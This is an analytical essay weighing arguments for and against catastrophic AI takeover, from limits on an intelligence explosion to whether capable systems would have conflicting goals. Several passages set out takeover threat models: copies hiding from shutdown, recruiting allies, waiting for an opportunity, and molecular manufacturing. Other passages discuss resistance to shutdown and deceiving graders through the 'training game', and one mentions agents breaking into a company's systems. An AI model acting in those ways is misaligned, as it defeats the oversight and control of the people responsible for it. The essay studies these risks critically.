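Better extrapolation from small experiments might remove the limit that scarce compute places on research. A company that can predict the result of a full-size run from one that uses a thousandth of the compute can run a thousand experiments with the compute it would have spent on one. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. If this skill stayed fixed, it would only raise the limit on research effort, but continued improvement could keep raising it, and a large AI workforce would have good reason to work on that.

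Automated researchers also need chips to run on, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a separate constraint from the compute for experiments and the compute for training the next model. A company could ease all three constraints for a while by diverting chips it uses to serve customers, though it would lose the revenue.

Limited compute would stop a software intelligence explosion if experiments must grow with the largest training runs and extrapolation from smaller experiments doesn't improve. Otherwise, it would slow the explosion down. There is too little evidence to say which is more likely.

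### The tasks that are left

Karnofsky's PASTA has to automate all the human activities needed to speed up science, and he considers that requirement the weakest point in his argument. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he accepts that full automation would transform the world but asks what would happen if AI could do only 99% of the work.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives one answer. If a share f of the work becomes S times faster and the rest does not change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

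1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the formula to scientific progress. If AI makes 40% of the work 90 times faster, overall progress is only about 1.65 times as fast. If it makes 90% of the work 100 times faster, the overall speedup is about 9 times, and at 99% it is about 50 times.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share goes 100 times faster | That share takes no time at all |
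|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 91 times | 1,000 times |

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (March 2026) uses the same rule to explain Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a chain of insights, each building on the last, the paper puts the greatest possible speed-up at about tenfold, however many agents do the routine part. The 90% is an assumption, and the tenfold limit holds only if each insight takes as long as it does now. Agents that think faster can get through the chain sooner, even though adding more agents doesn't help.

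If the shares refer to working hours, the ninefold limit already assumes that the company moves people from the automated work to the rest, so doing this can't raise the limit. In a company with 100 researchers, for example, 90 might write code and run experiments while 10 choose the problems and interpret the results. If AI takes over the work of the 90 and the company dismisses them, the other 10 still choose problems at the same pace, so the research costs less but is hardly any faster. The company approaches a tenfold speed-up only if all 90 move to choosing and interpreting, are as good at it as the original 10, and don't get in one another's way. Some of them would probably lack the research judgement, so the real gain would be smaller.

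Amdahl's law also assumes that every task is needed in fixed proportion. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones accounts for the strength of the bottlenecks as well as the share of tasks AI performs and its productivity at them. A weak bottleneck can be partly worked around. For example, if interpreting ambiguous results takes scarce human time, agents could repeat each experiment until the result was clear.

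The more important reply is that the human share, meaning the share of tasks that only people can do, may shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models greater efficiency, which gives a company more AI labour from the same chips, separately from greater capability, which reduces the human share. When tasks are complements, extra efficiency is soon of little use because the company already has more AI labour than its people can keep up with. Extra capability raises the maximum speed-up. If each doubling of AI quality halved the human share, a company that started with 10% of the work left for people would have 1.25% left after three doublings, and its maximum speed-up would rise from 10-fold to 80-fold.

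A fixed human share of the work limits how far research can accelerate, but a share that shrinks quickly enough only delays the acceleration. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a theoretical model of economic growth in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Chan and colleagues cite this result as indirect evidence and acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow research. The last few tasks could be automated quickly, or they could take the longest because they are the hardest.

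### Steps that have to happen in order

Full automation would not make every step fast. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which allows at most four new models a year if each has to be trained from scratch before work on the next begins. This limits the number of new models but not how much each one improves on the last. If every model were twice as good as the one before, the fourth would be 16 times as good as the model the company started with.

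Long training runs are more likely to delay an acceleration than to prevent it, because developers can keep improving a model after its main run and can shorten the run by training more efficiently. If efficiency triples, a run that took three months can reach the same standard in one. But Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach can go, and a company that wants the best possible model may use the extra efficiency to train a better one for the full three months.

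Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, makes a broader version of this objection. A laboratory that doubles its staff may get the same result twice, and the second copy is worth almost nothing, whereas a factory that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many goods. Standard growth models partly account for this by assuming that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, but they apply the same discount however many researchers there are. In these models, if the exponent on the number of researchers (λ) is 0.8, a millionfold increase in researchers makes progress about 63,000 times as fast, so a year's progress would take about eight minutes.

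Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this kind of extrapolation implausible. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. He argues that only a limited amount of research labour can usefully work in parallel at any moment. The limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever helps people or agents divide up work and combine the results. A good simulator of the factory would raise the limit, because engineers could then test many changes at once.

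What happens after full automation then depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth of the AI workforce, the standard result holds.
- If it falls behind the workforce but still improves faster than technology in general, progress explodes more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress but does not make it accelerate indefinitely.

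Automated researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-off jump. But the copies also share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

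*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would have negligible impact. Trammell expects automation to speed up research greatly and probably to produce a technological explosion, but he argues that past growth rates can't establish when. He proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, for the same length of time, to see how many agents it takes before adding more stops helping. Until somebody does this on a large scale, it remains unclear whether this limit would delay the feedback loop or cap it.

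### Data and feedback

Language models have been trained mostly on text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues report that, on current trends, new internet data will not appear fast enough after 2028 to sustain even today's pace of progress. Expert demonstrations may also run short, because people will struggle to demonstrate work they can't do themselves.

Companies have partly replaced both with reinforcement learning, which lets models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. An employee of a leading AI company told the workshop behind CSET's report that he was using AI to generate about a thousand new practice environments, far more than he could have made himself. When a computer can check the answers, the supply of training data depends mostly on compute.

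Much of AI research gives quick, clear feedback. An agent can change a training method, run it and measure whether the model learned faster. In biology, feedback from real experiments is slower, noisier and more expensive, so an agent gets much less of it from practice. The same is true of choosing research directions, even inside an AI company.

*From AGI to ASI* raises the possibility that an "abstraction barrier" could keep AI trained mainly on human work from going beyond the concepts people already have. AlphaZero became better than human players without learning from human games, so the barrier doesn't apply where a system can learn from clear results alone. It is unclear whether the barrier applies to inventing scientific concepts, since no program can score a new concept.

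A shortage of data would limit an acceleration to certain kinds of work more than stop it. CSET's report describes a company that fully automates its AI research but lacks the "last-mile" data it would need to use the resulting systems in other industries.

### Automating hardware research too

All of this assumes a fixed stock of hardware, but that stock has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to an Epoch AI figure cited in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. If AI also took over chip research, better AI would lead to better chips, which would run more AI researchers and more experiments.

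Davidson and colleagues model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Automation strengthens two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software and hardware speed up research on both. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and more compute. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

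If AI did the same share of tasks in every sector, a share of only 13% would be enough for explosive growth, and 8% would double long-run growth. Automating hardware research contributes much more than automating the production of ordinary goods, because diminishing returns have historically been far weaker in hardware research. In one simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years. Infinite output is impossible, so the six years are best read as the time by which the model has broken down.

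The calculation behind the 13% figure assumes there are no bottlenecks, and that plentiful AI labor on some tasks can make up for scarce human labor on others. The figure therefore can't be used against people who expect bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues think bottlenecks are important. With bottlenecks, adding AI workers has less and less effect and growth trails off, unless AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. The same researchers also warn that growth only just above the threshold could take many decades to explode.

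Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop on its own would be enough to keep progress accelerating: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These odds draw on an earlier stage of the same mathematical work as the growth model, so they don't independently support it.

The hardware loops are more likely to sustain an acceleration but are slower, because new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. If limited compute blocked a purely software-driven explosion, extra hardware might still allow an explosion later. But if experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, a company that used its new chips to make those runs larger would need larger experiments too, and could run no more of them than before.

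### Where experts divide

In July 2025 CSET brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts from leading companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half behind closed doors. Those with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some key areas. CSET's report found that they often talked past each other because they had different pictures of automation in mind, and it describes four:

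- In the *explosion* picture, AI does a growing share of research and makes it 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive, overcoming each bottleneck soon after reaching it.
- In the *fizzle* picture, AI also does a growing share, but the research yields too little to keep the improvement going.
- In the *Amdahl's law* picture, some tasks never become automatic, and progress stays at a pace people can manage.
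- In the *expanding pie* picture, progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

The participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but disagreed on how likely it was. According to the report, evidence is unlikely to settle the matter in advance. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, one side could see a sign of limited intelligence, while the other could see a fault in the tools that would soon be fixed. When AI automates more tasks, people who expect slow progress can reply that those tasks were the easy ones.

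Both replies would be more convincing if people made them before seeing the results. Someone who expects Amdahl's law to limit the speedup could name the tasks that AI will still be unable to do in two years, and someone who expects an explosion could say how soon AI will do them.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives a more detailed picture of researchers' opinions. It is based on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, held in August and September 2025, with the 25 people who accepted out of 182 invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

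Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Yet 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen interviewees separated having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two people instead thought that AI can easily produce ideas and that the hard part is telling which ones are good.

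Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved false. Sceptics pointed out that the companies depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate, and some interviewees noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. Academics also have professional reasons for doubt. One said that anyone who raised the subject in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

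The numbers are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. Only 14% of those invited took part, and Field and colleagues found ten of the 25 participants through personal networks and recommendations. They also recruited seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and people who write about an idea are more likely than their colleagues to take it seriously.

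## Whether research ability gives power over the physical world

Faster AI research directly produces only better software. Premise 3 adds that a system can turn its research ability into power, and keep that power while people try to take it away. It might do this by inventing technology that nobody else has, by running so many copies of itself that people can't keep up, or by gradually taking over factories.

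### Molecular machines

Yudkowsky makes the boldest claim, writing in the MIRI-hosted version of *AGI Ruin* that a capable enough system with a reasonable connection to the outside world "will not find it difficult" to gain overwhelming abilities that don't depend on human infrastructure. His example is molecular manufacturing, or making things with molecule-sized machines. The system designs proteins, orders them from commercial suppliers, and bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know its identity to combine them. The result is a tiny, crude factory that builds better machines, which copy themselves and eventually kill everyone. In this scenario, the system doesn't need its own laboratory, and it doesn't have to defeat an army because nobody knows there is a conflict until it is over.

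Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model", meaning that a much better mind than his would find a plan at least as good, so refuting the example wouldn't refute the claim. This makes the claim hard to test, but it has some basis. Living cells are molecular machines that copy themselves, so physics allows something of the kind. Yudkowsky also notes that critics ask less often how even a superintelligence could predict protein folding, now that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has made such predictions routine.

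Another item on Yudkowsky's list is that developers can't train a system to build nanotechnology by letting it fail a million times, because the failures would cost too much, so the system has to rely on abilities it learned elsewhere. He uses this to argue that good behaviour learned in safe training must carry over to dangerous situations, but it is also a reason to doubt that the system could build nanotechnology. A system that has never built a molecular machine would have to get one working in very few attempts, through helpers who don't know what they are making and so can't explain what went wrong.

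### Designing without trial and error

*Contra EY*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, disputes this assumption. It accepts that people sometimes build things very fast. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made the first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. But both drew on decades of earlier work. By the post's count, inventions with little to build on took decades: 27 years from the Wright brothers' first efforts to mass-produced aircraft, 36 years from synthetic mRNA to a mass-produced vaccine, and 40 years from relativity to the atomic bomb. AI would need people to carry out its experiments, so the post expects similar delays however clever the AI is.

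These figures depend heavily on where the count starts and stops. Armies were buying thousands of aircraft a year by 1916, long before the date the post gives for mass production. The atomic bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission. Hardly anyone was working on these inventions for much of the time counted, so the dates are weak evidence of how long a determined effort would take.

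The time an invention takes depends on how many rounds of experiment it needs and how long each round takes. Suppose people need 100 rounds to invent a molecular machine, each with two weeks of thinking and two weeks in the laboratory. They would finish in just under eight years. A system that thinks instantly but needs the same experiments would take just under four years. If better theories meant it needed only ten rounds, it would take 20 weeks. In this example, instant thinking halves the time, and needing fewer experiments cuts the remaining time by 90%.

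Nobody knows how far good theory could replace experiments here. AlphaFold shows that it can sometimes replace a great many. But AlphaFold learned from a huge collection of protein structures that laboratories had determined over decades, and no such collection exists for artificial machines that copy themselves. *Contra EY* also points out that AlphaFold 2 gave one stable shape per protein, although proteins change shape with their surroundings, and left out the other molecules they work with. Later versions partly address these limitations. The evidence from protein folding doesn't establish that a system would need very few experiments, though it might.

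Yudkowsky's case for danger rests only partly on nanotechnology. He also counts a system as dangerous if it can hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or if it understands people well enough to operate them like machinery, and neither ability requires a laboratory.

### Takeover by numbers

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) argues that AI could defeat humanity without any new science. It assumes only that AI can do anything a person working remotely can do. Karnofsky estimates that the hardware used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware. His estimate rests on an older forecast of training costs and is well above the 20 million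 researchers that Chan and colleagues estimate for OpenAI, but even 20 million is more than the workforce of most countries.

Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation on Earth using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming, even though the attackers would not be physically present.

Unlike people on another planet, who would have their own power stations, the AI copies would run on computers that people own and can switch off. Karnofsky accepts that this makes a takeover harder, but expects the copies to find somewhere safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent buildings and servers for them, a government might make a deal with them, or they might pretend to do a company's work while using its machines for their own purposes. From there they could earn money, recruit people and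 arm themselves until attacking them became as unattractive as attacking a small, well-armed country is now.

Running many copies would help an AI gain power over the physical world less than one might expect. A hundred million copies trading on financial markets would compete with one another for the same profits. Copies hidden in a data centre would have to leave enough computing power for the work its owners expect, or someone would look into the slowdown. A suspicious government could freeze bank accounts and cut off electricity. A small hidden group could avoid most of these problems, but it would lack the advantage of numbers, at least at first.

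Defenders would have AI too, but Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies or countries doesn't help if their AI systems all have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate with each other. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of the AIs against the total strength of the humans. This follows from his stated assumption, since he sets aside why AI systems would turn on people and asks only what would happen if they did so together. But if systems from different developers had different aims, one of them could gain by exposing another. And if even a third of the world's AI workers reliably served people, they could search for stolen computing power and suspicious payments about as fast as the others could hide them.

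### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor think arguments like Karnofsky's move too easily from what AI can do to what it can control. In their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), "normal" means comparable to electricity or the internet. They therefore expect AI to have very large effects, but over decades, because inventing a method, turning it into products and getting organisations to adopt them all take time, and faster invention does little to speed up adoption. They reject fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent.

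In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor divide intelligence into capability and power. Capability is what a system can do if given the chance, and power is what it can actually change, which depends on its tools, its access and what other people allow. A brilliant engineer without a budget or a security pass has a lot of capability but hardly any power. Their paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, attributes humanity's power to its tools more than to raw intelligence. People could therefore keep control of very capable AI by limiting what it can reach, auditing its work and installing automatic fail-safes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

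Narayanan (2026), in the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried by it. In a later note on Anthropic's automation figures, he predicted that even if AI took over every task that anyone could specify, people would still do the hard-to-define work in between. He considers this human bottleneck essential for people to stay in control. He thinks the balance could break if AI improved itself in a closed loop without people, and he regards regulating such a loop as better than limiting compute.

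In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab on 10 November. They call advanced AI transformative, but say its effects will be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by progress in capabilities. They reject the view that superintelligence will simply remove these bottlenecks. They want serious reform of institutions, and they want society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become the central defence against AI risks, with alignment as only one part of a broader set.

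Capability and power are worth distinguishing, and arguments for premise 3 often fail to do so. But some capabilities are ways of getting power. A system that is good at hacking or persuasion can get access that nobody meant to give it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July. They gained nothing lasting, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but they were also much weaker than the systems that premise 3 is about. Access controls also work only while people want to keep them, and an owner may give AI control of a factory because it is cheaper than paying a manager.

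### An industrial explosion

If AI gained industrial power this way, it might meet no opposition for a long time. Researchers at Forethought use the term "industrial explosion" for a process in which robots and factories build more robots and factories, with less and less human labour. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, describes three phases in which AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves without people, and finally manufacturing becomes precise to the atom. Yudkowsky's scenario begins with atomically precise manufacturing, the last of these phases.

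*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast such an economy could grow if the only new technology were AI that can do human work and operate robots. Binder starts from 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today people consume about four-fifths of the economy's output, because extra factories would have no workers. If factories could also make the workers, far more output could go into expansion, and the economy could double about once a year. If half of output went to consumption, it would double every 20 months.

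Growth would start much more slowly, because few robots exist and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) think manufacturers could plausibly be making 5–10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, up from about 16,000 in 2025, if robots suddenly became useful enough to create enormous demand at the end of 2027. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes enough of some types for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories take six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries.

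A robot that ran day and night would work about four times as many hours as a person, so ten million robots could replace about 40 million workers, or a little over 1% of the world's workforce. Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that help build other robots, so very capable AI might do better. Wartime experience suggests that urgency doesn't remove the early delays. In the Second World War, even with enormous government funding, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

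Growth might then accelerate. *The industrial explosion* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling took a year and this pattern continued, the number would become infinite after two to ten years, so some physical limit would have to slow growth first. One possible limit, raised in a reader's comment on the piece, is the energy needed to make solar panels. If a panel took a year to generate that much energy, an industry that ran only on solar power could double no faster than about every eight months, even if it used all its power to make panels. Davidson and MacAskill discuss doubling times as short as a week, which would require panels to generate, in about ten days, the energy used to make them.

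Binder also argues that if robots could do all but one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. But a displaced lorry driver may not be able to polish mirrors for a chip-making machine. The tables have a related weakness, since they record what an industry pays for a machine but not how many companies know how to make one.

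Narayanan and Kapoor see slow adoption as the main obstacle, but Binder is less concerned about it. He thinks AI workers would spread through the economy more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains, and that a delay of a few years matters little when the arrival date of such AI is uncertain by 20 years. Yet employers also restrict what skilled newcomers may approve or handle, and they tend to relax those restrictions slowly. Regulation could slow adoption further, but a country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, covers why such competition makes restraint unstable. Countries can also use their industrial output to make weapons, and when economies double every year, a two-year lead means four times the production.

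That power belongs at first to whoever owns the factories. Binder worries that governments might treat their citizens worse once they no longer needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Industrial growth supports premise 3 only if AI systems end up directing the machines and the owners can no longer overrule them. Such growth would make a takeover easier, because people would already have built everything it requires and put AI in charge of it for ordinary commercial reasons.

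### Rebuilding ASML

In October 2021, in comments on the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky and the researcher Carl Shulman discussed how hard it would be to enforce a ban on AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Yudkowsky asked whether the rest of the world would be stuck for years if aliens landed and carried off some of ASML's staff.

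Shulman took the question to include ASML's suppliers, since one of its most advanced machines has over 100,000 parts, many of them unique. He thought people would fail to rebuild the capacity in two years but would succeed in ten. Yudkowsky said this sounded reasonable, as far as he knew. By then China had spent tens of billions of dollars on its own chip industry without catching up, although it had won some of the market for older kinds of chips. Shulman thought a trillion dollars would give it a much better chance. But even with money, tacit knowledge is slow to acquire, because people learn it by working alongside experts and can't fully write it down. China was trying to get it by hiring people away from the existing companies.

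Their question was about people, and AI would be worse off in some ways and better off in others. In the alien scenario, people would still have every other factory in the world and some of ASML's staff, whereas an AI that had got rid of people would have only the machines it could already operate. On the other hand, once one copy of the AI had learned a trade, every copy would know it. AI could also settle for older, slower chips that are much easier to make, and while people were still around, it could hire ASML's engineers, as China tried to.

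Two to ten years is neither a minimum nor a maximum for AI. The estimate is still useful because Yudkowsky accepted it, and he is among the people least likely to exaggerate such obstacles. In his own scenario, AI avoids the problem by growing its machinery from molecules instead of taking over the chip industry. If molecular manufacturing turned out to need years of experiments, the AI in his scenario would depend on people for as long as the AI in other people's scenarios.

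### Reasons to wait or bargain

As long as a system depends on human labour, it would endanger itself by killing people or provoking them into switching it off. *Contra EY* quotes a comment that no factory on Earth runs entirely without people, who have to load materials, move work between production lines and refit the machines for each new product. A factory takes 14 to 24 weeks to turn raw materials into finished chips. The post predicts that AI would need at least 30 years to stop relying on people for supplies. That looks too long if Binder's growth rates are even roughly right, but dependence would still matter unless the estimate were too long by a factor of ten or more.

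An AI system that wanted power would have good reason to behave well while it still depended on people, so its good behaviour during that period would be weak evidence of good aims. Karnofsky's Cold Takes describes AI systems "mostly waiting for an opportunity" while people, for profit, give them more hardware and more responsibility. He compares them to a discontented population that doesn't revolt until it sees a real chance of winning. He expects some warning signs, but points out that civil wars have them too and still break out quickly.

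Waiting would be risky for the system as well. Developers replace their models every few months, so a system that planned to act in ten years would have to avoid retirement or trust its successors to pursue the same goals. Monitoring might also improve in the meantime. Under that pressure, the system might act early, when its chances were poor, and alert people to the danger. It might instead bargain, because the more an economy relied on its work, the more people would lose if that work stopped. Karnofsky's list of ways to recruit human allies includes honest promises as well as threats and deception.

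None of this restrains a system that doesn't care what happens to it afterwards. *Contra EY* addresses this case by arguing that people could already attempt most of the resulting disasters without AI, and that the rest would need the same slow experiments as any new technology. The first point isn't very comforting, because few of the people who would want to cause such a disaster have the expertise, and a capable AI could supply it.

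If AI already ran much of the economy and the armed forces, people might lose the ability to overrule it within months, but a system that cares about its future might go on needing them for many years. It would need them only briefly after taking control if molecular manufacturing proved easy, or if people had already automated mines, power stations and chip factories. Otherwise, if Shulman's range is a fair guide for AI, a system that took control in 2028 would still need human engineers to make new chips in 2030, and perhaps as late as 2038.

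## Whether such systems would have goals that conflict with ours

Premise 4 is that, by default, very capable systems will have aims their developers did not intend, and that those aims will bring them into conflict with people. Without this premise, a system able to take over mines, power stations and chip factories might have no reason to do so. Rob Bensinger bases his argument for the premise on the kind of work people want AI to do, and Ajeya Cotra bases hers on the way companies train it.

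Neither argument requires a system to have feelings or to dislike anyone. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger counts a system as having goals if it chooses outputs that steer the world towards particular outcomes. The system may have several goals, its goals may change over time, and a group of systems may do the steering together. He contrasts this with the sphex, a wasp that carries out fixed routines regardless of the outcome.

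### Instrumental convergence

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom set out the case for instrumental convergence, the idea that the same few things help with almost any goal. Whether its goal is to cure malaria or to factor large numbers, a system will do better if it stays switched on, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent and controls more money and hardware. It could resist shutdown without fearing death, just by working out that it can't finish the job if it's switched off. As Yudkowsky puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". He and his colleagues at MIRI tried and failed to define an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to get itself shut down.

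Charities and universities also want money and try to stay open, but they don't threaten anyone. Bensinger therefore says his conclusion needs a stronger claim, which he calls catastrophic instrumental convergence. This is the claim that a wide variety of goals favour killing everyone if a system could do it reliably enough and with few enough resources. He thinks this is true unless the system values human welfare for its own sake, because people use resources that the system could use and might build a rival to it.

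The more a system could get peacefully, the easier and more reliable an opportunity to seize control would have to be for the system to take it. Suppose a system cares only about finishing one project, and has a 90% chance of finishing if it cooperates with people. If it tries to seize control, it will finish if it wins but not if it loses. Seizing control is then the better bet only if its chance of winning is above 90%. If people are likely to cancel the project, so that cooperating offers only a 20% chance of finishing, seizing control is the better bet at any chance of winning above 20%. A system that wants as much computing power as possible, and can get only 1% of the world's by cooperating, would do better to try to seize control even if its chance of winning were only slightly above 1%.

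A reader commenting on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objects that an AI would plan to overpower people only if it were almost certain to win and would lose very little in doing so. This is true of a system with modest goals that people are happy to help with, but not of one whose goals have no natural limit or are ones people would want to block.

### The argument from plans

Bensinger himself prefers an argument with almost no mention of goals. His example is whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as the original does, but in this case faster.

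1. Take every plan that anyone could write down, and keep those that would produce fast whole-brain emulation if somebody carried them out.
2. The task is so hard that a successful plan usually involves gaining knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things.
3. A plan is likelier to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats.
4. People's bodies, food, water and air are resources, and people are potential threats.
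5. So a plan drawn at random from the successful ones would very probably kill everyone.
6. Present methods are on course to produce AI whose plans resemble random draws more than they resemble the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans.

Bensinger thinks the danger comes from the task, so AI appears only in the last step. Pressing a button to carry out a randomly drawn plan would be just as dangerous if a mindless machine had printed it.

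Bensinger accepts that harmless plans exist. One reader compared him to a hunter-gatherer who can't imagine anyone building airliners without enslaving half of society. He replied that people could build whole-brain emulation safely in many ways. He worries about powerful optimisation that leaves human welfare out of the objective.

Step 5 depends on how strongly the draw favors short plans, and Bensinger gives no formula for this. The usual formula halves a plan's weight for each extra binary digit, so a plan ten times as likely to succeed as another becomes the less likely draw if it is more than about three digits longer. Directions for gathering every resource and removing every threat would surely take more than three digits. But a very short plan might be to build a powerful search process and carry out whatever plan it finds. The danger would then come from the plan it finds, which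 brings the argument back to how people build such processes.

Step 6 is weaker. Bensinger concedes in a footnote that neither random plans nor brilliant humans approximate machine learning systems particularly well. He argues that people trust plans in ordinary life because the plans are weak or because they come from other humans, who share a great deal of psychology that keeps most of their plans tolerable. In his view, AI lacks that psychology and won't stay weak.

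Even if harmless plans are rare, training might favour them strongly enough to make up for it. If one successful plan in 1,000 is harmless, but training makes a system 10,000 times likelier to produce any given harmless plan than any given harmful one, about 91% of the plans it produces will be harmless. If only one in a billion is harmless, almost none will be, even with the same training. Nobody knows how rare harmless plans are or how strongly training would favour them. The argument from plans therefore gives a good reason to think that training must favour harmless plans strongly, but no reason to think it will fail to do so.

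### What training rewards

Cotra gives such a reason in her 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagines a company that trains one large model to do research through a computer, as a remote scientist would. Human graders rate its results, and training strengthens whatever earns high ratings. The company takes the obvious precautions, such as penalising any bad behaviour it sees.

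Graders make mistakes, so training can reward a model for misleading them. Suppose a grader gives an honest report of a weak result 5 points, and gives a misleading report 9 points if it is convincing and 0 if it isn't. Misleading reports will score higher on average if they succeed more than about 56% of the time. A model that understands its situation, including what the graders can see and what they want to hear, can learn to predict when a misleading report will succeed. Honesty will earn the highest score in most cases, but a model that is honest only when honesty scores best will do at least as well in every case. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Penalizing the deceptions that graders catch may teach the model either to stop deceiving or to deceive more carefully.

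Once the company has thousands of AI copies doing research that people can barely follow, the copies have less reason to behave well. A copy whose goal is high ratings could secure them permanently by taking control of the computers that record them. Control would also help a copy that had acquired some other goal.

In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo suggested that a company could train a system on a large amount of data rewarding obedience, until obedience constrained it about as strongly as the survival instinct constrains people. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strongly as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness. People have no such instinct, because evolution selected for offspring but produced a desire for sex, which people can satisfy while using contraception. Ngo answered that our ancestors couldn't have aimed at genetic fitness because they had no concept of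 it. Language models, by contrast, plainly do have a concept of obedience. But they also have a concept of what graders will approve of, and Cotra worries that the training rewards match that concept slightly better.

Cotra's argument is strongest for the parts of research that are hardest to check, such as judging whether a line of work is promising. It is weaker on the step from cheating to seizing power. Models do cheat on tests, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, but a system whose only goal is a high score on today's task has little reason to seize power. Training might also leave a model with a patchwork of habits, some honest and some not, and no overall aim that a takeover would serve. Cotra's conclusion also applies only to companies that take no specific countermeasures, as her title says.

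### Human text and short tasks

Language models learn to produce human writing before anyone rewards them for results, so their plans are much less like random draws than Bensinger's argument suggests. For example, a model asked how to fund a laboratory proposes grants because people do. Under Anthropic's persona selection model, a theory of this kind, a language model learns from text to play many characters, and later training selects one. If that character is decent, it might also behave decently in situations it wasn't trained on.

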